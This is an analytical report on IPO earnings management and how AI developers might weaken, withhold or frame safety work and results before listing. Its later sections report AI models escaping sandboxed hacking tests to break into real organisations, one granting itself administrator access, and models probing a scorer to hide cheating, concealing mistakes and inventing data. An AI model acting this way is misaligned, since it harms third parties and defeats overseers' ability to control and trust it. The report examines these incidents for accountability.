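The other problem comes from dividing accruals by assets. Suppose a company has $20 million of assets, raises $60 million in its IPO and spends $6 million of it on inventory. Divided by its assets at the start of the year, that purchase adds 30% to its accruals, which could by itself put the company in the most aggressive quartile. By the end of the year its assets are $80 million, so its average assets are $50 million, and dividing by that average makes the increase only 12%. The older method, which uses assets at the start of the year, therefore makes the company look as if it manipulated its earnings when it only spent money it had raised.

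Armstrong, Foster and Taylor examined the same question in 2016. Ertimur and colleagues report that the three researchers found high abnormal accruals in the IPO year but could not link them to the offer price or to share trading by officers and directors. The three traced part of the accruals to fast growth, as companies put their IPO proceeds into inventory and customer credit, and linked later poor returns to low cash flow. But companies with higher abnormal accruals were more likely to face SEC enforcement action, so growth probably does not explain all of the accruals.

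### Profits before the lock-up ends

Ertimur and colleagues used quarterly accounts to find when the high accruals appear. They studied American IPOs from 1990 to 2013 and divided accruals by average assets, which avoids most of the problem with the older method. In about half of their sample, the lock-up ended between the company's second and third quarterly results after the IPO. The table shows the average for these companies.

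| Quarterly results | Companies | Abnormal accruals (% of average assets) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Last before the IPO | 473 | −1.1 |
| First after the IPO | 1,071 | −0.2 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Last before the lock-up ended | 1,119 | +1.3 |
| First after the lock-up ended | 1,239 | +1.0 |
| Second after the lock-up ended | 1,094 | +0.4 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Third after the lock-up ended | 1,159 | −0.8 |

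Companies reported unusually high profits around the time when early shareholders could first sell, but they did not seem to inflate the last results investors saw before the IPO. A percentage point of assets is about a third of what the median company in the study earned in a whole year, which was 2.9% of its assets.

The authors think venture capital funds and other early investors put pressure on managers, since these investors often sit on the board and help decide who runs the company. The accruals were high where the authors expected heavy selling, and about zero where they did not. They were also high at companies that few analysts followed, but about zero at the quarter of companies with the most analysts following them. Companies at greater risk of lawsuits had slightly lower accruals, but this difference could be due to chance.

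Investors did not seem to notice the abnormal accruals. Share prices reacted to surprisingly good profits about as strongly at companies with high abnormal accruals as at others. Shares of companies with above-median accruals before the lock-up ended then did 21% worse than comparable shares over three years, while those of companies with below-median accruals did no worse. However, another common way of measuring returns showed clear underperformance only in the first year.

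This is the strongest evidence for deliberate inflation, but it does not fully rule out growth as an explanation. In annual accounts, abnormal accruals averaged 1.9% of assets when the lock-up ended in the same financial year as the IPO, and about zero when it ended in the next. The paper treats this as evidence that the lock-up matters. But companies whose lock-up ended in the same year had also listed earlier in that year, so they had more time to spend the proceeds on inventory and customer credit. The quarterly tests handle this problem better because they adjust for the size of the proceeds and compare each company with itself at other times. The reversal a year later also fits deliberate inflation well.

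The evidence that companies do not inflate profits before the IPO is weaker than it looks. Only 623 of the 3,417 IPOs in the full sample had the data needed to measure accruals in the last results before the offering. Companies that published enough quarterly figures before listing may not be typical.

### What is left of the original finding

Researchers have repeatedly found high abnormal accruals in the IPO year. The link between these accruals and poor returns has also held up reasonably well, since Ertimur and colleagues found it in later data with a better measure. There is much weaker evidence that companies inflate their profits to raise the offer price, because some of the accruals come from growth and the rest seem to have more to do with insiders selling after the IPO than with the offer price. Gounopoulos et al. (2024), in *Do CFO career concerns matter*, still treat it as an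 open question whether an IPO makes companies more aggressive or more careful.

Some companies may shift profit into the offering year while others report carefully. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Quality of Financial Reporting Around Initial Public Offerings* (2025) reports that companies going public are less likely to misstate their accounts overall. But a minority get through the review and later have to correct their pre-IPO accounts. These companies had higher abnormal accruals beforehand than other IPO companies. High abnormal accruals are therefore a useful warning sign, even if the average company reports carefully.

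Companies may also be more tempted to inflate profits when they badly need the money. Ahmad-Zaluki, Campbell and Goodacre (2011), in *Earnings management in Malaysian IPOs*, studied 250 IPOs from 1990 to 2000 and found inflated profits mainly during the East Asian financial crisis of 1997 and 1998. Companies that reported aggressively had worse returns than conservative ones only if they listed in those years. For part of the period, many companies had to guarantee that they would reach most of the profit forecast in their prospectus, but the guarantee seems to have had little effect on their reporting.

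### Applying the method to AI developers

The innocent explanation is especially hard to rule out for AI developers because they grow so fast. Suppose a developer's sales rise in one year by three times its starting assets. If researchers have the coefficient on sales growth wrong by 0.05, their estimate of the developer's abnormal accruals is wrong by 15% of starting assets. That is enough to move a company from the median in the 1998 study to the most aggressive quartile. Researchers would also have to estimate the coefficient from companies that grow much more slowly, and assume it still holds at the developer's growth rate.

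The way developers pay for computing makes this worse. When a developer pays a cloud provider in advance for next year's computing, it spends the cash now but records the expense later, so its accruals rise by the full amount. Advance payments from customers lower accruals. Spending IPO proceeds as fast as Zhipu did can also produce large positive or negative accruals without any manipulation.

There are also few suitable companies to compare AI companies with, and some of these are rivals. *Torpedo Your Competition* (Billett, Ma and Yu, 2023) proposes that listed companies deliberately lower their own accruals when a competitor is about to go public, which makes the new company's accruals look abnormally high by comparison. One rival's tactics could change the benchmark a lot when the industry has only a few companies rather than dozens.

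A study of current accruals would also miss one of the largest estimates in some developers' accounts, which is how long their chips will last. If a company buys $10 billion of chips and spreads the cost evenly over four years, it records an expense of $2.5 billion a year. If it assumes six years, the expense falls to about $1.7 billion and annual profit rises by more than $800 million. Either assumption might be honest, since nobody knows exactly when newer chips will make the old ones uneconomic. But the choice is fairly easy to see, because companies usually state the useful lives they assume.

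The work on lock-ups gives a more useful prediction. If Ertimur and colleagues are right, buyers should be most careful with results published shortly before insiders can sell. For Anthropic these are the 2026 results, because their publication frees a large batch of locked-up shares. But there are reasons to expect less distortion than at the typical company in the study, which had $68 million of assets. Many analysts will study Anthropic's accounts, and the most closely followed companies in the study showed no sign of inflated results. Accruals also tended to be lower in the last quarter of the financial year, when investors and analysts look more closely.

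Safety reports are harder to check in this way because they have nothing equivalent to cash flow. Over a company's whole life, its profits have to add up to the cash it earned, so any profit it reports early is missing later. Safety results have no such constraint. If a developer reports that its model refused 98% of dangerous requests when a fair test would have given 90%, no later result has to be too low to make up for it, and the developer can overstate the results of later models by just as much.

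A model's record after release is only a rough substitute for the cash figures that researchers compare with profit. Serious incidents are rare, so a developer could exaggerate for years before one exposed it, and an incident can also follow an honest report. Researchers also can't easily estimate a normal safety result. Teoh, Wong and Rao needed at least ten comparable companies in each industry and year to estimate normal accruals, but there are few frontier developers, and they mostly run different tests. The closest equivalent to comparing profit with cash would be to have an outside evaluator repeat a developer's test on the same version of the model, which would provide a second measurement of the same thing.

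## Cutting safety work and loosening commitments before an offering

An outside evaluator can check a developer's published score by repeating the test, but cannot tell from this whether the developer gave its own testers less time than before or weakened its promise to act on the result. Both would be the safety equivalent of real activities management. Researchers have measured that practice around share sales, but mainly in ordinary business spending. The evidence on safety comes from companies under other kinds of financial pressure.

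### Raising profit by running the business differently

A company can offer discounts or easy credit so that customers buy this year instead of next. It can cut spending that brings in little money right away, such as research and advertising. A manufacturer can also make more than it sells. Suppose a factory has fixed costs of $10 million, spends another $5 on each unit, and sells a million units at $20. If it makes a million, each costs $15 and the profit is $5 million. If it makes 1.25 million, fixed costs fall from $10 to $8 a unit, and the same sales bring a profit of $7 million. The company has $1.25 million less cash and 250,000 unsold units, but its accounts are correct.

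*Accrual-Based and Real Earnings Management Activities around Seasoned Equity Offerings* (Cohen and Zarowin, 2008) cites a 2005 survey in which 80% of executives said they would cut spending on research, advertising and maintenance to reach a profit target. More than half said they would delay a new project, even if that slightly reduced the company's value. Auditors and regulators are less likely to question these decisions than an aggressive accounting estimate.

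Cohen and Zarowin looked for such behaviour around 1,511 American seasoned offerings between 1987 and 2006. They added together each company's spending on research, advertising, selling and administration, and used companies in the same industry and year to estimate how much it would normally spend:

expected spending/A = a(1/A) + b(S/A)

A is again assets at the start of the year, and S is last year's sales. They used last year's sales because a company that inflated this year's would seem to have cut its spending even if it had not. They estimated normal production costs and cash flow in a similar way. The table shows how far the median company was from normal, as a percentage of its assets.

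| Measure | Year before | Offering year | Year after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accruals | +0.8 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| Cash flow from operations | −2.5 | −4.6 | −3.1 |
| Production costs | −1.1 | +4.3 | −0.5 |
| Research, advertising, selling and administration | −0.1 | −0.4 | +0.1 |

Discounts and overproduction would lower cash flow and raise production costs in this way. Spending the new money on inventory would do the same, and dividing by assets at the start of the year exaggerates that effect, as it does with accruals. Growth explains the spending cut less easily, because a growing company should spend more than last year's sales predict. But the cut is small, about $470,000 for a company with the sample's median assets of $119 million, and spending had been further below normal, by 0.8% of assets, three years before the offering. The cut is therefore weak evidence that companies reduce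 research to prepare for a share sale.

In the published version, Cohen and Zarowin (2010) conclude that real activities management hurts later performance more than accrual management does. The medians in the 2008 draft support this only in part. Among the companies with the most aggressive accruals, the median return on assets was 3.6 points above the industry in the offering year, 2.3 below it a year later, and 0.8 below it in the third year. Among those with the most abnormal spending on research, advertising and overheads, it was 1.9 points above the industry in the offering year, 1.7 below it a year later, and still 1.8 below it in the third year. The first drop was larger after accrual management, but the damage from real cuts lasted longer. That makes sense because accruals reverse by themselves, unlike cuts to research.

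Investors may not account for cuts made before an offering. *Managing for the Moment* (Kothari, Mizik and Roychowdhury, 2016) found that cutting research and overheads around seasoned offerings predicted poor share returns afterwards more consistently than other forms of earnings management did.

Stricter checks on accounting may also lead companies to change how they operate instead of adjusting their accounts. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened American financial reporting rules, abnormal accruals around seasoned offerings fell by almost three quarters, according to Cohen and Zarowin's draft, while abnormal production costs rose. Spending on research and overheads did not clearly change. Companies with a large audit firm, or in industries that attract many lawsuits, relied more on real activities management. *Accounting quality and media attention around seasoned equity offerings*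 reports that press coverage, by contrast, reduced real activities management but had no effect on accruals, perhaps because journalists notice a closed laboratory more easily than an optimistic estimate.

### Injuries at companies under financial pressure

Safety spending is an obvious candidate for such cuts. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, point out that its benefits come slowly, and that serious accidents are too rare for managers to easily show investors what the spending achieved. Companies generally do not track how much they spend on it. Cohn and Wardlaw give the example of the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 workers. The US Chemical Safety Board blamed it partly on managers' decision under cost-cutting pressure not to replace a worn valve.

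Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, compared injury rates at companies whose profits met or just beat analysts' forecasts with rates at companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. A company that only narrowly meets forecasts is more likely to have strained to do so. They used 35,350 yearly workplace records from 868 companies, according to MEC&F Expert Engineers' *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017). Each year about one worker in 24 was injured at the companies that met or just beat forecasts, compared with one in 27 at the others, according to OHS Insider. The rate was about 12% higher in the first group, or between 5% and 15% higher with controls for other characteristics.

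Injuries at these companies rose with cuts in discretionary spending and with output per worker. The pattern is hard to explain by busy factories earning more and hurting more people, because injuries should then have been most common at companies that beat their forecasts comfortably. The link was weaker where injuries were more expensive for the company, as Caskey and Ozel explain in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017). These were heavily unionised industries, states where injuries raised compensation costs more, and companies with large government contracts, which they can lose over a poor safety record.

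Cohn and Wardlaw studied shortages of money rather than profit targets, using injury records from 2002 to 2009. When a company's debt relative to its assets rose by one standard deviation, its injury rate the next year was higher by 5.6% of the average rate. Later debt did not predict earlier injuries, which is evidence against accidents causing the borrowing.

They then used three events that changed some companies' cash flow for reasons unrelated to safety: a 2004 tax holiday on profits brought home from abroad, the start of the financial crisis, and large swings in the oil price. They compared affected companies with similar unaffected ones before and after each event. A one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow reduced injuries by roughly 8% to 12%. Unobserved differences between the companies could have biased any one comparison, but to explain all three results, they would have had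 to bias each comparison in the same direction.

Other research links financial markets to both worse and better workplace safety. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that safety got worse when lenders gained power over companies that had broken their loan terms. But *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found fewer injuries at companies that more analysts followed, and managers there were more likely to discuss safety on earnings calls. The effect of investors' scrutiny might therefore depend on whether they ask about safety or only about profit.

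Neither Caskey and Ozel nor Cohn and Wardlaw studied IPOs, and research that tracks injuries or pollution at companies as they go public is hard to find. The closest evidence is about companies going private. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw reported in 2017 that injury rates fell significantly after private equity firms bought companies, and argued that leaving the stock market relieved short-term pressure. But new owners also change many other things, which could also explain the drop.

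The two main studies have opposite implications for an offering. A company trying to reach a target before it sells shares may take more risks, but the money it raises should make safety easier to afford. Developers that spend their cash as fast as Zhipu did may well face the most pressure shortly before each new sale.

### Which cuts outsiders could see at an AI developer

A frontier developer that plans to list has little reason to cut its total research budget, because investors are paying for growth. It has more reason to move people and computing power from safety to products, or to release a model sooner. If it spends $10 billion a year on computing for research and lowers the share for safety from 5% to 3%, $200 million a year moves to other research. The total in the accounts stays the same, so Cohen and Zarowin's method would not detect the shift.

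| Change | What outsiders can see | What they usually cannot see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shorter testing before release | Release dates, and how long outside testers had access if they publish it | When internal testing began and what staff skipped |
| Fewer evaluators | Public departures and job advertisements | Staff who move to other teams |
| Less computing power for safety research | Fewer published results, perhaps a year later | How the developer divides its computing power |
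| Weaker promises | The wording of each version of its safety framework | What it would have done under the old wording |

Shorter testing is probably the closest parallel to Caskey and Ozel's findings on workload. A launch date chosen to suit a roadshow would put much the same pressure on evaluators as a profit target puts on factory workers. A late system card may be a sign of rushed testing, but a developer can also publish late after finishing its tests on time.

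Staff can see much that outsiders cannot. Devin Kim, a former engineer at xAI, sued the company and SpaceX in a California court on June 9, 2026, three days before SpaceX listed. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), he alleges that he complained repeatedly that xAI was neglecting safety in developing its chatbot Grok. He says Elon Musk expected proper safety testing, but Kim's supervisor, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, ignored Musk's instructions and rejected the safeguards Kim wanted. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports his claim that xAI fired him in September 2025, before he was due to present to its leaders on safety. The companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

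These are one side's allegations in a dispute over a dismissal. Even if they are true, the events happened at least nine months before the listing, and nothing in the reported claims links them to it. The timing of the suit is better evidence of the attention an IPO attracts than of why xAI dismissed him. Buyers of SpaceX shares had three days to consider claims about safety work that they could not have learned from xAI's publications.

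### How Anthropic's policy changed in 2026

Commitments are easier to track, because when a developer weakens them in public, readers can compare the old and new versions. Anthropic's voluntary safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, went through five versions in less than five months. The draft registration statement of June 1 came between the last two. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the following history.

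| Version | Date | Main changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.0 | February 24 | Rewrote the policy, dropping the commitment to hold back models without adequate safeguards whatever rivals do; added safety roadmaps and risk reports |
| 3.1 | April 2 | Clarified when AI counts as having automated AI research, and that Anthropic may pause even if its remaining commitments do not require it |
| 3.2 | April 29 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers; required regular briefings for the Trust |
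| 3.3 | May 26 | Revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, and the rules for updates on individual models |
| 3.4 | July 8 | Revised the automated-research threshold; gave fully unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance; required disclosure of redactions; let reports describe the situation up to 30 days before publication; let reviewers divide a report between them |

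*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a critical essay on Anthropic's IPO, quotes the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, whose system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fall behind. In that version, Anthropic also reserved the right to change its commitments if other developers did not match them. The 2024 version kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Since version 3.0, Anthropic has presented the most demanding measures as recommendations for the whole industry and said it "cannot commit to following" them alone.

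Two commitments to delay remain, and both apply only to "highly capable" models. Under the first, Anthropic will delay if it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. Under the second, it will delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, until its own precautions are as good as theirs. Neither commitment applies if a rival is close behind and has weak safeguards. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in other cases.

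A model counts as highly capable if it crosses the automated-research threshold, so the wording of that threshold determines when the commitments apply. One way to cross it is for AI to speed up progress dramatically. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), this meant progress at twice the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI. Version 3.4 also requires the rate to be twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much.

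Suppose capability never rose by more than 10 points a year in the past, and now rises by 12 with AI's help but would rise by only 6 without it. That meets the threshold in version 3.1, but version 3.4 requires 20. Anthropic says it wants to identify the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady overall pace might simply continue. This is a reasonable argument about what the threshold is for, but the change also makes the commitments to delay, and one requirement for outside review, harder to trigger.

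The weapons threshold now requires a more capable model but less destructive weapons. Version 3.1 covered AI that could significantly help, for example, a moderately resourced team of experts make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. The newer wording covers weapons with consequences comparable to COVID-19, but only if the model can replace scarce, world-class expertise that a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit.

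### Valuation, competition and other explanations

Critics connect the weaker promises with Anthropic's rising valuation. The company was worth about $4 billion when it published the first policy. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* points out that the pause commitment was still in place at a valuation of $183 billion in September 2025 but was gone at $380 billion in February 2026. Anthropic closed that funding round twelve days before it published version 3.0, and on May 28 it announced another at $965 billion. The author does not claim that the valuation caused the change. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* makes the stronger argument that a valuation based on rapid growth is incompatible with a promise to stop.

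Anthropic's stated reason is that if one developer pauses while others continue with weaker safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace and the world may be less safe. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, largely accepted this reasoning and noted that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard. GovAI also warned that companies which had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's might do the same.

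The valuations are weak evidence for the critics. Anthropic's value rose so steadily that almost any revision would have coincided with a higher valuation, including version 3.2, which strengthened the Trust. Its models were also becoming more capable, which made a promise to pause more likely to apply and therefore harder to keep. That would have happened even without an IPO.

Some loosening also came well before the draft filing. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the interval between its comprehensive assessments from three months to six, and in May 2025 it narrowed one of its security standards, which no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. SaferAI, which grades developers' risk management, lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 after the 2024 revision and to 1.7 a year later. But the company was raising money privately in those years, so these changes don't show how it would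 have behaved without investors to please.

Also in late February 2026, Anthropic refused to allow the US military unrestricted use of Claude, and the defense secretary declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic lost a $200 million contract and told a court that billions of dollars of revenue were in danger. A company concerned only with its share price would probably have compromised. But *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that customers could see this refusal and trusted Anthropic more because of it, whereas deciding not to train a model wins no customers.

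On the whole, the 2026 revisions gave Anthropic more freedom over what it builds, but also more reporting requirements and more oversight. Investors who want growth and good governance would welcome both changes. So would a company that sincerely thought pausing alone was useless but still wanted outsiders to judge its decisions.

Outsiders noticed the change. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* describes a prediction market on whether Anthropic would ever pause under its policy. The estimated chance fell with each revision of the policy, from about a third to about 2% by June 2026.

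## Withholding or delaying bad safety results

When a developer never publishes a test result, the omission is harder for outsiders to detect than a change to a published policy, which they can find by comparing two versions. Researchers can usually study hidden results only after someone outside the company has found them.

### Cyberattacks that companies kept quiet

Listed companies have to tell investors about cyberattacks that materially damage their business. But outsiders cannot detect most attacks, and managers judge which ones are material. *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compared attacks that companies disclosed with attacks that they withheld and outsiders later discovered. Share prices fell by about 3.6% in the month when a withheld attack was discovered, compared with about 0.7% for a disclosed one. Amir and colleagues conclude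 that managers tend to disclose the milder attacks and withhold the severe ones, as Dye's model of silence predicts.

The comparison probably overstates how much worse the withheld attacks were. Outsiders are more likely to discover a serious attack than a minor one, so minor attacks that companies withheld rarely enter the sample, and nobody knows how many withheld attacks are missing from it. Some investors may also have sold their shares because the company had hidden the attack, regardless of the damage it did.

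Even a small fall in the share price during an offering can cost a company a lot of money. If Anthropic's offer price had been 3.6% lower, it would have raised about $2.9 billion less, and a 0.7% fall would have cost it about $560 million. These percentages come from ordinary companies, though, and investors might see a break-in by an AI model partly as proof of the model's power.

Managers can also gain from withholding bad news by selling their own shares before it comes out. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found significant insider trading at companies that had withheld news of a cyberattack. Managers were more likely to trade ahead of the news where disclosure was left to their judgement than where state law clearly required it. AI developers mostly decide for themselves which safety incidents to publish, and many of their employees are waiting for a lock-up to end so they can sell shares.

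### When developers learned of the 2026 incidents and when they told the public

Developers test how well a new model can hack by giving it a fictional target in an environment that should be sealed off from the internet. In 2026, models from four developers got out of such tests and into the systems of real organisations. The Anthropic, Meta and Google models were taking tests from the same contractor, Irregular, and had internet access by mistake. OpenAI's models got out by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw.

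| Developer | When it happened | When the developer knew | When it told the public | Position in its fundraising |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI (attack on Hugging Face) | Mainly July 8–13 | July 20 | July 21 | Had filed for an IPO in June, which it later postponed |
| Anthropic (three incidents) | From April | July 24 | July 30 | SEC had held its draft since June 1 |
| Anthropic (fourth incident) | January | August | September 9 | Seven weeks before its public filing |
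| Meta | By late July | Probably late July | August 5 | Listed for years |
| Google (three incidents) | May | Late July | September 18 | Parent company listed for years |

OpenAI was the fastest, but it had little choice. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, explains that Hugging Face had already announced the attack on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that its own models were responsible.

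OpenAI had also missed earlier signs. About six weeks before the attack, an internal team saw agents (models working on their own) reaching the internet without permission, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but the staff on duty decided the test could continue. OpenAI published these facts on August 26, five weeks after its first announcement.

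After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched for similar cases. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which began on July 23 and had found three incidents by the next day. The company stopped its cybersecurity tests, tried to notify all three affected organisations on July 27, and disclosed the incidents publicly on July 30. The two organisations it reached had not noticed the break-ins, so the public might never have heard of them if Anthropic had not disclosed them.

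The review missed some transcripts of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found these in August while gathering material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, found nothing else as serious, and published the fourth incident on September 9.

Google waited much longer. Irregular said it notified all the relevant developers in late July, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). Google confirmed its incidents about seven weeks later, after *The Wall Street Journal* had reported them. *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that Google had contacted the affected companies but felt it did not have to tell the public. Expectations about such disclosures were unsettled, and in August Senator Blunt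 Rochester's office (2026) was still calling for federal disclosure requirements for tests of frontier models.

The dates in the table show how quickly each developer disclosed an incident after learning of it, which can be a small part of the total delay. Anthropic took six days to publish its first three incidents, but the earliest was by then about three months old. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months. Nobody had monitored these tests closely enough to see what was happening, and Anthropic says real-time monitoring would have helped expose the problem sooner.

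Fried and Sabin report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026) that OpenAI now promises to publish an incident within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, or within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations take longer. Such deadlines discourage a developer from hiding what it has found, but the developer can still avoid having bad results to report by not looking for problems.

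### How a safety report can mislead without a false sentence

The simplest way to mislead with true statements is to leave out a test. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never given its models a hacking exercise that mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real and couldn't be solved within the permitted scope. Its testing before release therefore gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe, although its system cards had described milder forms. Nothing suggests that Anthropic avoided the test on purpose, but readers can't tell from a system card whether a missing test was overlooked or deliberately avoided.

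The developer may also have tested **a different version of the model** from the one it sells. Early versions can behave better or worse than the final product. The January incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic gave as one reason it had not yet studied the incident as closely as the other three. That is reasonable if the company also discounts good results from early versions. A developer that cites the good results but dismisses the bad ones as out of date will make its model look safer than it is.

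Companies can also report selectively on their safeguards. The models in these tests ran without the safeguards that developers add to public products, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do. Anthropic later found that the safeguards for one of its public models, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three of its main incidents. The safeguards for automatic actions in its coding product would have blocked two, and a new monitor that reads models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the most worrying one. Anthropic published all three findings, but a company could publish only the first without saying anything false.

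**Late publication** means that customers choose a model before they can read its bad safety results. OpenAI disclosed in September that models had tried to conceal mistakes and had invented missing data during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had already released. Meta disclosed that a model had broken into another company but did not name the model. SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026) credits The Information with identifying it as Muse Spark 1.1, which Meta had released in July. Customers who relied on Meta's disclosure could not have known that it concerned a product they might be using. Meta promised a full retrospective after its investigation, according to Fortune (2026).

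Combining results can hide a serious weakness in a reassuring average. In Anthropic's simulated repeat of its worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. If a developer ran that scenario and 99 others equally often, and Mythos 5 did nothing wrong in the others, the developer could accurately report that it misbehaved in about 0.8% of tests. Written summaries can also hide details by grouping results together. In a July update, OpenAI (2026) described the four outside accounts that its models had used in connection with the Hugging Face attack, but referred to those from its other tests only as "a few accounts".

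A single good outcome can mislead in the same way. Anthropic wrote in July that its most recent model had stopped its attack once it realised its target was real, and the company was cautiously optimistic partly for that reason. When Anthropic later reran the model from points in the same transcript, the model continued the attack in most reruns. The original statement was true, but the model may have stopped by chance.

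**How the developer classifies an incident** also matters a great deal. In July, Anthropic called its three cases "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning the test setup was mainly to blame. This reading favoured a company that sells models, since a test setup is easier to repair than a model's behaviour. Anthropic withdrew it in September. It now thought its models had behaved recklessly and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It said its first analysis had relied too much on what the models claimed to believe, because it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

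OpenAI's first explanation also made its models' behavior look better than later findings did. In July, OpenAI wrote that the models had attacked Hugging Face to get the solutions to a test. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit research group, found that the models had already worked out how to produce the answers and had attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could hide their cheating from it.

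Both corrections made the models look worse. If haste were the only problem, early accounts should sometimes make models look too good and sometimes too bad, but two cases are far too few to establish a pattern. The companies had also started or invited the investigations that led to the corrections, and a developer that wanted to protect its first account could have refused METR access. Still, investors should treat a first account as provisional, especially if the company plans to set its share price before the full investigation is finished.

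**Models that never leave the company** can be left out of the usual reports. Anthropic promises a system card with each new model family it releases, so the promise does not cover an internal research model. One of Anthropic's incidents involved such a model, and an internal prototype was the main driver of the attack on Hugging Face. These models can be more capable than anything on sale and may run with fewer safeguards. Periodic risk reports can cover them, but less often and usually in less detail.

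OpenAI's July 28 update said that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face, which probably reassured customers waiting for its next model, Astra. A month later, OpenAI's technical report revealed that a different internal model, from the same family as Astra, had given itself administrator access to some of the company's own systems on July 19. This does not contradict the update, because the incident was not part of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI may not have known about the incident when it wrote the update, but readers of the update had no reason to suspect it.

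The amount of detail varies too. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) compared the victim's 23-page account from late July with OpenAI's short list of updates. OpenAI published its full 37-page report in August but left out the exact instructions it had given the models. METR and Redwood published 91 pages on the same day. OpenAI had asked them to examine only July 7 to 13, which excluded the warning signs in May and June, so they could describe in detail what the models did but not assess how OpenAI had handled the earlier warnings. Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader, covering transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and letting employees share confidential information.

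### Whether planned share sales explain the silence

A share offering cannot explain why a company withheld or delayed safety results before it planned to sell shares. Suppose a developer published its system cards 20 days late on average before it considered listing, and 25 days late in the year of its offering. The offering would account for at most the extra five days. The earliest of the six incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September happened in October 2025, about eight months before the company filed for an IPO. If staff noticed it at the time, their silence in the following months could hardly have been a response to the filing. It might have been a response to private fundraising, or there may have been no procedure for publishing such incidents. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the industry had no common framework with explicit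 disclosure standards.

Judging by the dates alone, an approaching IPO did not keep developers quiet about the 2026 incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic had both filed for an IPO, yet OpenAI published within one day of discovering its first incident and Anthropic within six. Google, whose parent company listed long ago, took about seven weeks and disclosed only after a newspaper had. Meta took perhaps one or two weeks.

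Factors other than the IPO filings could explain the companies' disclosure decisions. OpenAI's victim had already disclosed the attack, and investigators might have traced it to OpenAI anyway. Anthropic's announcement came nine days after OpenAI's, when journalists and politicians were asking every developer about its tests. By the time Google had to decide whether to disclose its incident, three competitors had disclosed similar cases, so another one would have told the public less about the general danger. Google's AI models are also only part of a much larger business, so an incident matters less to its share price, and Google had less reason either to hide the news or to release it early.

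A company that is about to list may also want unavoidable bad news to come out early. Anthropic made its July announcement 16 weeks before it priced its shares and its September announcement ten weeks before, so investors had time to read them and see that customers did not leave. If a journalist had revealed the same incidents during the roadshow, Anthropic might have had to delay the sale or lower the price. If they had come out after the listing, new shareholders could have accused the company of hiding them. Anthropic could not count on keeping the incidents secret, because Irregular knew about them and Anthropic had told at least two of the affected organisations.

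A company has less reason to stay silent about an incident when more people outside it know what happened. Outside testers can take the decision about whether to disclose an incident away from the developer entirely. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on August 4 that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access for that test.

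OpenAI's record fits this explanation. The company took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack within a day of finding the evidence. But several of the incidents it published in September happened largely inside its own systems, and outsiders probably knew little about them. Fried and Sabin do not report when OpenAI first noticed each incident, so the comparison is only suggestive.

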